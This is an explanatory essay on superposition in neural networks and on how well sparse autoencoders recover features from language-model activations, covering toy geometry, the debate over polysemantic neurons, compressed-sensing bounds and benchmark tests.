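### Three features in a plane

Three directions fit in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

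$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with value $t$, the three dot products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving $(t, 0, 0)$. Any feature that is active alone can be recovered exactly this way, at any strength.

Two active features interfere with each other. If both have the value 1, the reading is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the right features appear at half their strength. If the first has the value 1 and the second 0.4, the reading is (0.8, 0, 0), so the second feature wrongly reads as 0. The weaker feature reads as 0 whenever it is less than half as strong as the other.

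The three directions add up to zero, so if all three features fire equally, $h$ is (0, 0), the same as when none of them fire. No decoder can tell these two cases apart, because it receives the same activation in both. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features leaves $h$ unchanged. For example, the feature values (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) give the same activation, and we can prefer the first only by assuming that few features are active.

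### A code without its decoder

If trained language models store features this way, an activation is already a code. Earlier layers compress a long, sparse list of features into a few thousand numbers, and later layers extract the features they use. Elhage and colleagues suggest that such a network noisily simulates a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

Someone interpreting a network can record as many activations as they like, but they don't know what the features are, how many there are or which directions represent them. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover these features. In the toy model, the encoder compresses features into $h$ and the decoder reads them out. A sparse autoencoder trained on $h$ reverses these roles, so its encoder reads out the features and its decoder combines them to reconstruct $h$.

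The toy model shows that even a very simple network can learn to use superposition when features are sparse and dimensions are scarce, but it can't show that language models do, because Elhage and colleagues built both conditions into the setup. They say it is very unclear which of the results generalize to real networks.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Interest in superposition began with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated properties. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain this, because each feature cannot have its own neuron when features outnumber neurons, but there are other explanations.

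Suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons, so that each neuron responds to one feature. Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. The neurons' values become

$$0.71\,(x_1 - x_2) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.71\,(x_1 + x_2),$$

and each neuron responds to both features. The two directions are still at right angles and do not interfere. Rotating them back recovers both features perfectly, using a linear map and no assumption about sparsity. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue that a definition of superposition should refer to the feature directions and not to the neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists two further ways for neurons to be polysemantic without superposition. The network may represent features nonlinearly, or it may represent the input compositionally without using separate features at all.

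Mixing can also be an accident of training. Shi and colleagues describe networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron. But the random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and a penalty that encourages sparsity, or noise during training, keeps both features on that neuron. Such accidents need not be rare. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron.

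We can't tell from a list of polysemantic neurons how many features there are or whether their directions overlap. If the neurons are polysemantic only because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes, a code as wide as the activation would be enough to undo the rotation.

### Evidence from trained networks

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for particular properties in the neurons of language models. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, on at most $k$ neurons for different values of $k$. A probe with $k = 1$ succeeds only if a single neuron tracks the property. In the early layers, many properties required a combination of several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition, but a rotation of the features relative to the neurons would also spread a property over several neurons. In the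 middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one property.

The output of a language model gives a firmer count. The last step of the model, the head, has one direction for each token in the vocabulary and scores each possible next token by its dot product with the final activation. The smallest GPT-2 model has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so these directions have to overlap. For $F$ directions of length 1, a bound given by Shi and colleagues implies that the average squared overlap between pairs is at least

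$$\frac{F-n}{n(F-1)},$$

which is close to $1/n$ when $F$ is much larger than $n$. For GPT-2 this means a typical overlap of at least 0.036. Shi and colleagues also describe a geometric argument that a model's loss should fall in proportion to $1/n$ as the model gets wider. Measurements on language models support a connection, but its mechanism is still unclear.

The head uses far more directions than it has dimensions, but that may not count as storing 50,257 features. All the scores are weighted sums of the same 768 numbers, so they cannot vary independently. The model mostly has to give the right few tokens the highest scores, which is much easier than recovering every value.

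Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to count features directly. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculated each latent's share $q_i$ of the total activity. The effective number of features is then

$$e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i .$$

Four latents with equal shares count as four features, while three latents with shares of one half, one quarter and one quarter count as 2.8. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the number of features per neuron, and a result above 1 indicates superposition.

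In toy models, where the true arrangement is known, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the correct value. Bereska and colleagues also trained networks on algorithmic tasks and found no more features than neurons, probably because the inputs to such tasks are not sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the count peaked in the early MLPs and then declined. But the measure's accuracy depends on the sparse autoencoder, which is built on the assumption that the first two premises are true. If the autoencoder split one curved feature into ten latents, all ten would add to the count.

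### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had earlier helped discover some of the best-known polysemantic neurons, which were in an image classifier called InceptionV1. One of them responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article he co-wrote, also showed a car feature that seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons.

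Cammarata now interprets the first neuron as a detector of V-shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store the car feature, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This matters for superposition, which requires that features can be read back.

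He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and the training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original network were interpretable, but Cammarata judges 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new one to be easily interpretable. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated features to share them, neurons in the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated features. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. *Zoom In* was part of an earlier project on InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to that project and uses sparse autoencoders to get around them. If Cammarata is right, better training would have removed much of that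 obstacle.

Cammarata and his colleagues used AI tools to examine what makes neurons in language models fire, treating each neuron's positive and negative values as two separate poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, they estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata estimates about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in the older GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons.

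Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to offshoots of what it already detects during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. In another case, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, a neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses, once decoded, also contained "pr" words.

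The percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. He notes that including a neuron's weaker responses adds related meanings. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison, because the two figures come from different models, tools and standards. GPT-2 XL went from 1.7 to 70 per cent, but the tools and the standard changed there too.

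A looser description of a neuron fits more inputs, so the best safeguard is to test whether the description predicts the neuron's activity. Tigges and colleagues did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents describe each neuron, then gave the description to another model, which acted as a judge. The judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since even a vague description rules out most random text. In a harder test, the judge predicted the neuron's value token by token where the neuron was strongly active. Tigges and colleagues then switched the neuron off and substituted the predicted values, which undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a substitution could have repaired. They concluded that most neurons have a single or dominant role, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

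*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Two unrelated subjects activate this neuron, but it adds only one concept to the output, so whether it has one meaning or two depends on which definition is used.

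Neurons are also an alternative to sparse autoencoders for tracing computations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and using them doesn't require training a second network.

Even if most neurons have one main function, a network may also store features as combinations of neurons. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers may be able to understand part of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that they have missed nothing, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could contribute to something quite different when it fires together with another.

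All these results concern MLP neurons. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron as a hidden unit of an MLP, and the residual stream has no such units, so their findings aren't direct evidence about it. Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects MLPs and the residual stream to need different tools. He thinks MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but for the residual stream he favours a method that finds small subspaces, where one feature can span several dimensions.

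If Cammarata is right about neurons, the case for superposition in the residual stream may become stronger. Each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers has 6,400 neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to a stream of 1,600 dimensions. If 70 per cent of these neurons have one main meaning, a single layer adds about 4,500 meaningful vectors, nearly three for every dimension. Unless most of these vectors are redundant, the stream carries more features than it has dimensions. Many of them may be near-duplicates, though, and later layers may not be able to read all of them separately.

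## Unpacking as an inverse problem

Compression starts from the original data and looks for a shorter description. Unpacking starts from an activation $h = \sum_i x_i w_i$, which may already be such a description, and looks for the feature values $x_i$ behind it. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem, because it works back from a result to its causes. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe it as trying to invert "a very rectangular matrix". The two tasks can use the same kind of network and the same loss, but they differ in almost everything else:

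| | Compression | Unpacking |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The original data | Activations, without the features or their directions |
| Sought | A short code from which to rebuild the data | The features and their values |
| Success | Low error for the length of the code | Each latent follows one feature |
| Effect of more width | Lower error, longer code | Room for more features, but also for fragments and mixtures of them |
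| How failure looks | The output differs from the input | The output may match the input perfectly |

Reconstruction is the aim of compression but only a check in unpacking. A high error means that the dictionary has missed something. A low error is only weak evidence that the dictionary is correct, because many wrong dictionaries also reconstruct well.

### A second bottleneck

If an activation is a compressed list of features, compressing it again will not bring the list back. Take the three directions at 120 degrees from the toy model, and suppose the features are independent and all have variance $v$. The covariance matrix of $h$ is

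$$C = v \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i w_i^{\top} = v \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is $1.5v$ in every direction, out of a total of $3v$. A linear code with one latent therefore loses half the variance whichever direction it uses, so training favors no direction and the latent could align with a feature only by chance. Even if it aligned with the first feature, it would measure $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$, and a third of its variance would come from the other two features.

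Making the features rarer would not help, because the covariance depends on their variances and directions. The variance is equal in every direction whether the features are almost always off or almost always on. If one feature varied more than the others, this would no longer be true, but three directions at 120 degrees still could not all be principal directions. A second latent would make the reconstruction perfect, but the autoencoder would still have only two latents for three features, and the latents' axes would be arbitrary.

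### One activation, two explanations

A wider code has room for all the features, but different combinations of features can then produce the same activation. For example, if three features are known to have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from the sparse coding example, the activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from the third feature at strength 1, or from the first two at strengths 0.6 and 0.8. As before, the L1 penalty favours the third feature alone, because the penalty is 1 rather than 1.4. If the first two features were actually the active ones, this answer is wrong in every entry, even though the reconstruction error is zero.

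Sparsity is therefore an assumption about how the activation was produced, and it is more reliable when features are rarer. If each feature is active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, then the third feature alone is 99 times as likely to be active as the first two alone. If each is active on half of tokens, the two cases are equally likely.

A large collection of activations contains evidence that a single activation lacks. The first two features can produce the same activation as the third only when their strengths are in the ratio of 3 to 4. If their strengths vary freely, their sums scatter over the quarter of the plane between the axes, while the third feature produces a dense line of points through it. But if the first two features always occurred together in that ratio, they would produce the same line, and no amount of data would be enough to distinguish the two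 explanations.

### Known directions

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse vectors from few measurements. It usually assumes the directions are known.

Suppose two different codes, each with at most $s$ nonzero entries, give the same activation. Their difference then has at most $2s$ nonzero entries, and the dictionary maps it to zero. This cannot happen if every set of $2s$ directions is linearly independent, which requires at least $2s$ dimensions. In the plane, codes with one active feature are unique as long as no two directions lie on the same line, but codes with two active features are not unique, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

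Uniqueness does not give us a practical way to find the code, or any protection against noise. For that, the dictionary has to satisfy a stronger condition called the restricted isometry property. With the directions as the columns of $W$, it requires that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Wz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$ and some small $\delta$. Any few directions must behave almost as if they were at right angles. Random directions have this property with high probability once the number of dimensions reaches about $s\log(F/s)$, up to a constant factor. We can then find the code by minimizing the sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce $h$, and the result is exactly right for every combination of up to $s$ active features.

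Like sparse coding, this procedure has to solve an optimization problem for each activation. The next layer of a network starts with weighted sums, so it matters how much a single linear readout can recover. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that people often treat as one: that a network stores features linearly, and that it can read them linearly. A readout vector $b_i$ gives

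$$b_i \cdot h = x_i\,(b_i\cdot w_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} x_j\,(b_i\cdot w_j),$$

where the sum is interference. They require the error to stay below a fixed $\varepsilon$ for every feature and every input with at most $s$ active features, whose values may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. They prove that about $s^2 \log F$ dimensions are enough and that at least about

$$\frac{s^2}{\log s}\,\log\frac{F}{s}$$

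are necessary, provided $s$ is small compared with $F$.

The factor $s^2$ comes from assuming the worst case. If up to $s$ features can interfere and their interference all has the same sign, each overlap must be below $\varepsilon/s$ to keep the total below $\varepsilon$. Fitting $F$ random directions with overlaps below $\mu$ takes about $(\log F)/\mu^2$ dimensions, and setting $\mu = \varepsilon/s$ gives $s^2(\log F)/\varepsilon^2$.

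Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better by considering the table of all products $b_i \cdot w_j$. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most $n$, because each vector has $n$ entries. A theorem by Alon implies that a table with such a diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if $n$ is too small, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/s$. By Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, some readout then receives this much interference from at least $2s$ other features. At least $s$ of them push the readout in the same direction, so an input that activates only $s$ of those, at full strength, moves it by more than $\varepsilon$.

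They also show that adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout barely changes the requirement. Neither reverses the order of the readings, so if the ReLU's output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the plain linear reading does too. Earlier we saw a ReLU recover two rare features from one dimension far better than any linear readout. The results are compatible because that example measured the average error, and inputs with both features active were too rare to add much to it.

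The average case is much more favourable in general. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes a set of $s$ active features and then draws all the directions at random. The overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so the interference grows with $\sqrt{s}$ instead of $s$. Without noise, every reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

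$$n \ge \frac{2s}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2F}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ now stands for the allowed chance of failure. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with an error of up to 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this formula permits 26 active features. Under the same conditions, the random construction of Garg and colleagues guarantees only three, but it covers every combination of three.

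| Readout | Dimensions, up to constants | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization | $s\log(F/s)$ | Exact values for every combination |
| One linear readout | $s^2\log F$ | Error below $\varepsilon$ for every combination |
| One linear readout | $s\log F$ | Error below $\varepsilon$ for most combinations |

The relevant guarantee depends on the inputs. If a model mostly sees familiar combinations, the last guarantee can be enough. Training can also make interference useful. Vompa notes that features which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions and so reinforce each other. This doesn't help when a text is about Christmas in July. These formulas are at best a rough guide to what a trained model can store, because its directions are not random.

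A feature can also be stored along one direction and read along another. In the two-cause example, the first cause acts along (1, 0), but it is recovered by reading along (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the second cause's direction. Garg and colleagues construct dictionaries in which every feature's two directions are almost perpendicular. If both vectors must have a length close to 1, however, the two directions nearly coincide. In a sparse autoencoder, a latent's encoder weights give the reading direction and its decoder column gives the storage direction, so neither has to be singled out as the feature's true direction.

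### Unknown directions

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) points out that we can't realistically assume we know a network's directions. We have to estimate the dictionary and the codes together from the activations alone.

A linear autoencoder cannot recover the individual features because any invertible mixing of its latents leaves the loss unchanged. Sparsity removes most of that freedom, since a mixture of sparse latents is usually no longer sparse. If two features are active at a time in a space of many dimensions, every activation lies on the plane spanned by the directions of its two features. The plane for features 1 and 2 and the plane for features 1 and 3 cross in a single line, which is the direction of feature 1. Finding the planes and where they cross would therefore recover the dictionary. If features 1 and 2 only ever occurred with each other, no crossing would identify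 their directions.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version of this for two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data. Their theorem needs four conditions:

- Both autoencoders reconstruct practically every input with at most a small error.
- The restricted isometry property holds for the latents that any two inputs activate between them.
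- Each latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs share, and any two latents sometimes appear without each other.
- The values of the active latents vary freely.

The two dictionaries and their codes then agree up to order and sign, and any remaining discrepancy shrinks to zero as the error does. Nobody could check all possible combinations, but the second condition concerns only those that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate it for a trained autoencoder.

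The theorem is about agreement between runs, which is weaker than finding the network's own features because two runs could agree on a wrong answer. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. The first condition is also hard to meet. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, scaled to length 1, the autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained had mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18.

They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents. With the three directions in the plane, for example, one encoder might represent (0.6, 0.8) with the third latent and another with the first two, although both use the same decoder and reconstruct the point exactly.

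*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a sparse autoencoder recovers the values of known features. In one example, three features have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and their directions are 120 degrees apart. An encoder that uses exactly the right directions returns (0.3, 0, 0). The squared error is 0.50 in the feature values but only 0.03 in the reconstruction. All three values are too low by similar amounts, and these errors nearly cancel in the decoder because the directions add up to zero.

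Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions minimize the reconstruction error, and that the code recovers the features, when two conditions hold. The features must be so rare that two are almost never active together, and all directions must be at least 90 degrees from each other. At most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can be that far apart, so the theorem covers at most two features per dimension, far fewer than the superposition hypothesis allows.

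Cui and colleagues also state that this solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents, if there are exactly as many latents as features. Uniqueness needs a further condition. Four features along the positive and negative axes of a plane satisfy all the stated conditions, but if we rotate the whole dictionary by 45 degrees, its four latents still reconstruct every vector in the plane perfectly. For a feature of strength 1, the rotated dictionary needs two latents with values that add up to 1.41, while the original needs one latent with the value 1. A sparsity penalty would distinguish the two dictionaries, but the loss they analyse doesn't include one.

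The penalty can also favor a wrong dictionary. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and every dog is also an animal. A text about a dog activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. If the normalized sum of the two directions replaces the "dog" direction in the dictionary, a single latent reconstructs the dog text with the value 1.41, and the "animal" latent is needed only for other animals. The new dictionary has the same size and the same reconstruction with a lower penalty, but its "animal" latent no longer activates for dogs.

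Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that every dictionary of this kind must meet to minimize the loss, without assuming how the data arose. Under these conditions, no latent in an optimal dictionary turns on only when another is on, so the dictionary cannot contain both "animal" and "dog" in their ordinary senses, whether or not the language model does. Features meet the conditions more easily if each takes its full range of values while the others are off, or if they are mutually exclusive categories.

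Dorrell also works out that as the dictionary gets wider, its latents make finer distinctions, until each ray of data (all the activations that point the same way) has its own latent. So there is no width at which the optimal dictionary must match the network's features and stop changing.

A limit on the number of active latents can also be misleading if it is too low. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an autoencoder which mixes correlated features can then reconstruct better than one with the correct features. For example, suppose two perpendicular features are usually both absent, and the remaining inputs contain the first, the second or both, equally often and at strength 1. An autoencoder has two latents but can use only one at a time. If its directions are correct, it misses a feature whenever both are present, and its average squared error on these remaining inputs is 0.33. Turning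 each latent's direction 22.5 degrees towards the other lowers the error to 0.20, so training would move away from the correct dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* concludes that most sparse autoencoders in use allow too few active latents, and proposes a way to find the right number from how strongly the activations project onto the decoder's directions.

According to Shi and colleagues, every result showing that the underlying directions can be identified relies on explicit assumptions or on extra access to the system. One algorithm they describe recovers more directions than there are dimensions by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. A sparse autoencoder usually gets only a sample of activations, so its user would need to know that the assumptions hold for that sample or that violating them does little harm. A latent with a recognizable meaning is not evidence of either.

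### The limits of a one-layer encoder

Even a perfect dictionary leaves the encoder with the problem of finding each code. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU cannot recover every sparse code if there are more features than dimensions and two or more can be active at once. The proof is short:

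1. Activate each feature alone, at strength 1, and record the encoder's readings before the ReLU in a table $M$. The reading for the active feature must be 1, and the others must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes them.
2. Activate features $i$ and $j$ together. The readings add up, so the reading for feature $i$ is now $1 + M_{ij}$, where $M_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature $j$. It must still be 1, so $M_{ij} = 0$.
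3. The same holds for every pair, so $M$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, which gives it rank $F$. But the readings all come from $n$ numbers, so the rank is at most $n$, which is less than $F$.

An iterative solver avoids this limit by repeatedly correcting its code to reduce the reconstruction error. In the example of Cui and colleagues, the feature values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce the same activation, and no method can tell them apart without further assumptions. The sparser one is the best answer we can hope for. The one-layer encoder returned (0.3, 0, 0), which misses the second feature. Starting from that code, the solver subtracts the reconstruction from the activation, applies the encoder's weights to the remainder, adds the result to the code and sets any negative values to zero. This first correction gives (0.3, 0.15, 0), which recovers the second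 feature. Repeating the step gives (0.375, 0.15, 0), then (0.375, 0.1875, 0), and the code approaches (0.4, 0.2, 0).

O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem sets a strict standard, because it requires exact values for every possible code. Earlier work had shown that one-layer encoders can succeed with high probability on typical codes if their weights start close to the true dictionary. To measure the gap in practice, they compared a sparse autoencoder with iterative sparse coding on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When each method had to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, the codes from sparse coding correlated with the true values over 10 per cent better than those from the sparse autoencoder. Sparse coding's advantage was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible.

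Bricken and colleagues still saw a reason to choose the simple encoder. They worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and find features that the language model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at detecting features as the model's next layer. On this view, the gap between the encoder and iterative methods is partly useful, because it helps exclude features the model doesn't use. If a feature takes a hundred optimization steps to extract, the model probably isn't using it, and listing it would misdescribe the model.

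O'Neill and colleagues reply that activations come from many rounds of computation, so limiting the encoder to one layer is too restrictive. They trained three autoencoders with 16,896 latents on activations from GPT-2 Small and had a language model describe 500 latents from each. A second copy of that language model then used the descriptions to predict which passages would activate each latent. The median score for these predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.6 for both the ordinary encoder and the iterative solver, and 0.83 for an encoder with one extra hidden layer. This counts against the fear that stronger encoders produce unreadable latents, but it doesn't answer the original worry, because a latent can be easy to describe and still correspond to nothing that GPT-2 uses.

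A different reply is that the model can use many layers to read a feature. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery, with each layer refining the previous layer's estimate. If trained models do this, they could pack features more densely than any one-layer encoder can read, and sparse autoencoders would miss some important features. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and Vompa calls the link to real language models speculative.

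Tests on real activations have given mixed results. Vompa replaced the activations at one layer of Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from several autoencoders, each with 32 active latents. A one-pass TopK encoder raised the model's loss by 0.100. An encoder that chose one latent at a time, subtracting its contribution before choosing the next, raised it by only 0.041. Another iterative encoder, which adjusted all its latents together over 16 steps, raised it by 0.132. All three explained about 99.9 per cent of the variance, so that measure could not have distinguished them. Vompa's explanation is that a few latents have enormous values in language models, and subtracting their contributions first lets an encoder detect the smaller ones.

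Nelson and colleagues compared a one-pass encoder with a five-step one by training each several times from different random weights. They measured agreement between two runs as the share of latents active in either run that were active in both. On artificial data built from a random dictionary of 4,096 directions, the five-step encoder raised agreement from 49 to almost 100 per cent. On Pythia-160M it lowered agreement from 53 to 38 per cent, even though it reduced the reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues attribute the drop to difficulties in training. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations, unlike the artificial data, are not sparse sums of directions from a fixed dictionary.

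## What sparse autoencoders recover from activations

Nobody knows what a language model's true features are, so researchers cannot check a dictionary against them. They have therefore also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from directions they chose. These activations satisfy the three premises behind unpacking by construction, so any failure must come from the method.

### Artificial activations

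Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, ran an early test of this kind at the AI company Conjecture. They built vectors of 256 numbers from 512 features, each a random direction, with about five active at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They trained an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on these vectors and compared its decoder columns with the true directions using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For each feature they took the highest cosine with any column, then averaged these values over all features.

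The average came close to 1 for penalties spanning almost a tenfold range, and dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features still recovered nearly all the features. If the penalty was too weak, the autoencoder reconstructed its input well but used the wrong directions. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reports a successful replication and mentions two more.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the task harder. They packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and active latents. They counted a feature as recovered if some column had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other current designs recovered almost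 none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features.

When some features were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds little to an autoencoder's average reconstruction error. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so variance explained could not be used to tell which had recovered more features.

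Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested the plain design, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions and an average of up to eight active at once. Plascencia varied the penalty, the number of latents and the share of features that were nested, so that one could be active only when another was, like "dog" and "animal". A feature counted as recovered only if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

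None of 200 training runs recovered all 256 features. The average share recovered was below 1 per cent in nine of the ten settings and 3.6 per cent in the tenth, which had 512 latents. The typical best cosine for a feature was between 0.47 and 0.73, while random directions would reach about 0.35. Reconstruction was almost perfect throughout, but the codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. Doubling the training time at one setting made no difference. A further 3,300 runs with the usual training procedure covered many more settings, and the best setting recovered an average of 4.6 per cent of the features.

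The penalties may have been too weak. In Plascencia's loss, a penalty of weight $\lambda$ lowers the value of a feature that is active alone by $\lambda$. Feature values lay between 1 and 2, so the strongest penalty, 0.01, would shrink such a feature by at most 1 per cent. But the match with the true directions was already worse at 0.01 than at 0.003.

| Test | Dimensions | Features | Active at once | Share recovered |
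|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | 256 | 512 | 5 | Nearly all |
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal frequencies | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 99.9% (TopK), almost none (others) |
| Korznikov and colleagues, unequal frequencies | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 43% (TopK), 7–9% (others) |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | Up to 8 | At most 3.6% |

These results are compatible because the criteria and tasks differ. Even with known directions, sparse recovery needs a number of dimensions proportional to $s\log(F/s)$. The number of dimensions was about 11 times $s\ln(F/s)$ in Sharkey and colleagues' work, about 2.3 times in Plascencia's, and about equal to it in Korznikov and colleagues'. We can't calculate this ratio for language models because both $F$ and $s$ are unknown.

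Sparse autoencoders can be tested on networks trained on board games, because some of the features these networks learn are known. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer that had learned to predict moves from records of chess games. Such a network has to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves, so Karvonen and colleagues scored how well single latents could detect properties of the board. The best autoencoders scored 0.48, against 0.11 for autoencoders trained on a copy of the network with random weights. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the same activations, scored 0.98. The autoencoders had clearly picked up something the network had learned, but they missed much of what the probes could read.

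### Language models, from one layer to GPT-4

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) measured interpretability with an automated score of how well a language model's description of a latent predicts the latent's activity. To test causal effect, they used a task in which a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the right name. They could pinpoint the features involved more precisely than with other methods. They also studied a few latents in detail and found that changing them had predictable effects on the output.

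Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. Some latents seemed to track a specific kind of token, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. For these latents, the researchers calculated how much more likely such tokens were when the latent was active. To test whether a latent affected the model's output, they held it at a high value while the model generated text. When they did this with the Arabic latent, for example, the model produced Arabic text.

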